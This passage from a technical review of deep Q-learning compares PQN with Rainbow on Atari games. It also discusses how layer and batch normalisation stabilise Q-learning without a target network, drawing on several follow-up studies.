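| Rainbow | 200 million | 100 | 12.5 million | 239 | 230 | 43 |

PQN matched Rainbow's overall performance in about a fiftieth of the time, although it used twice as many frames. Results varied widely by game. PQN scored 45,574 on Asteroids, compared with Rainbow's 2,713, but only 38,709 on Asterix, compared with Rainbow's 428,200. Under a stricter protocol, with occasional repeated actions and no end-of-episode signal when the player loses a life, PQN needed 800 million frames and almost five hours to beat Rainbow. Each Atari result is an average of only three runs.

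These experiments show that Q-learning can work well without a target network, but Theorem 2 does not explain why. Gallici and colleagues used the ℓ² penalty only on Baird's example, so the theorem does not cover the update they used to train the Atari networks. A table in the paper still lists convergence as an advantage of PQN over DQN and PPO.

Layer normalisation may contribute to PQN's stability, since removing it significantly lowered performance on the ten games. Fresh data from many parallel games may also help, because they stay close to the current policy and so reduce the mismatch in the off-policy part. But this closeness does not seem essential, since a version with a replay buffer of a million transitions reached the same final performance, though it took about six times as long. PQN also still learned, though less well, when at least 70% of its actions were random throughout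 training.

*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) found that, for the same total amount of data, playing more games in parallel helped PQN more than playing each game for longer.

### Other explanations and later tests

Layer normalisation may improve stability partly by changing how a network generalises. In an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, the kernel between a training input and a distant one can be large. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* reports that layer normalisation reduces this value and that it kept Q-learning stable on a simulated walking task with fixed data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that a single normalisation layer keeps a network's outputs bounded however far an input lies from the training data. Both findings are relevant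 when next states are missing from the dataset, but bounded values at those states can still be wrong.

In *How Does Layer Normalization Improve Deep Q-learning?*, Snyder, Daneshmand and Wei studied interference between updates and the relation to tabular Q-learning. In their experiments with fixed datasets on four classic control tasks, layer normalisation appeared to be among the most effective kinds of normalisation.

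Gallici and colleagues preferred layer normalisation to batch normalisation because using batch normalisation throughout the network could lower PQN's Atari scores. Batch normalisation rescales each unit using its mean and variance over a batch of inputs. In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026) traced the lower scores to running averages from earlier batches, which can be out of date because the network and the states it receives keep changing. Using statistics from the current batch for every calculation removed the problem.

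On 26 Atari games, with ten runs of 400 million frames per game, PQN reached a final score of 4.59 with this form of batch normalisation and 4.14 with layer normalisation, where the score is the average of the middle half of the human-normalised results. With a classification loss instead of the squared error, both versions scored about 4.67. Batch normalisation therefore also stabilises PQN, and the length limit in Theorem 2 cannot fully explain the stability, because batch normalisation does not impose that limit on each input.

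*Normalization and Effective Learning Rates in Reinforcement Learning* describes how normalisation can also slow learning. If ε is negligible and the first activation preserves scale, as ReLU does, doubling M leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the gradient. The same step size then changes M by only a quarter as much relative to its length. The network therefore learns more slowly as its weights grow during training, and may slow down before it has adapted to new targets.

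Palenicek and colleagues also tested normalisation in C51, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns and uses a target network and replay buffer. With layer normalisation alone, performance improved as the number of updates per environment step rose to two, levelled off between two and four, and fell beyond four. Keeping the weights at a fixed length and lowering the learning rate during training let the network benefit from many more updates, but the experiment does not separate the two effects because they made both changes together.
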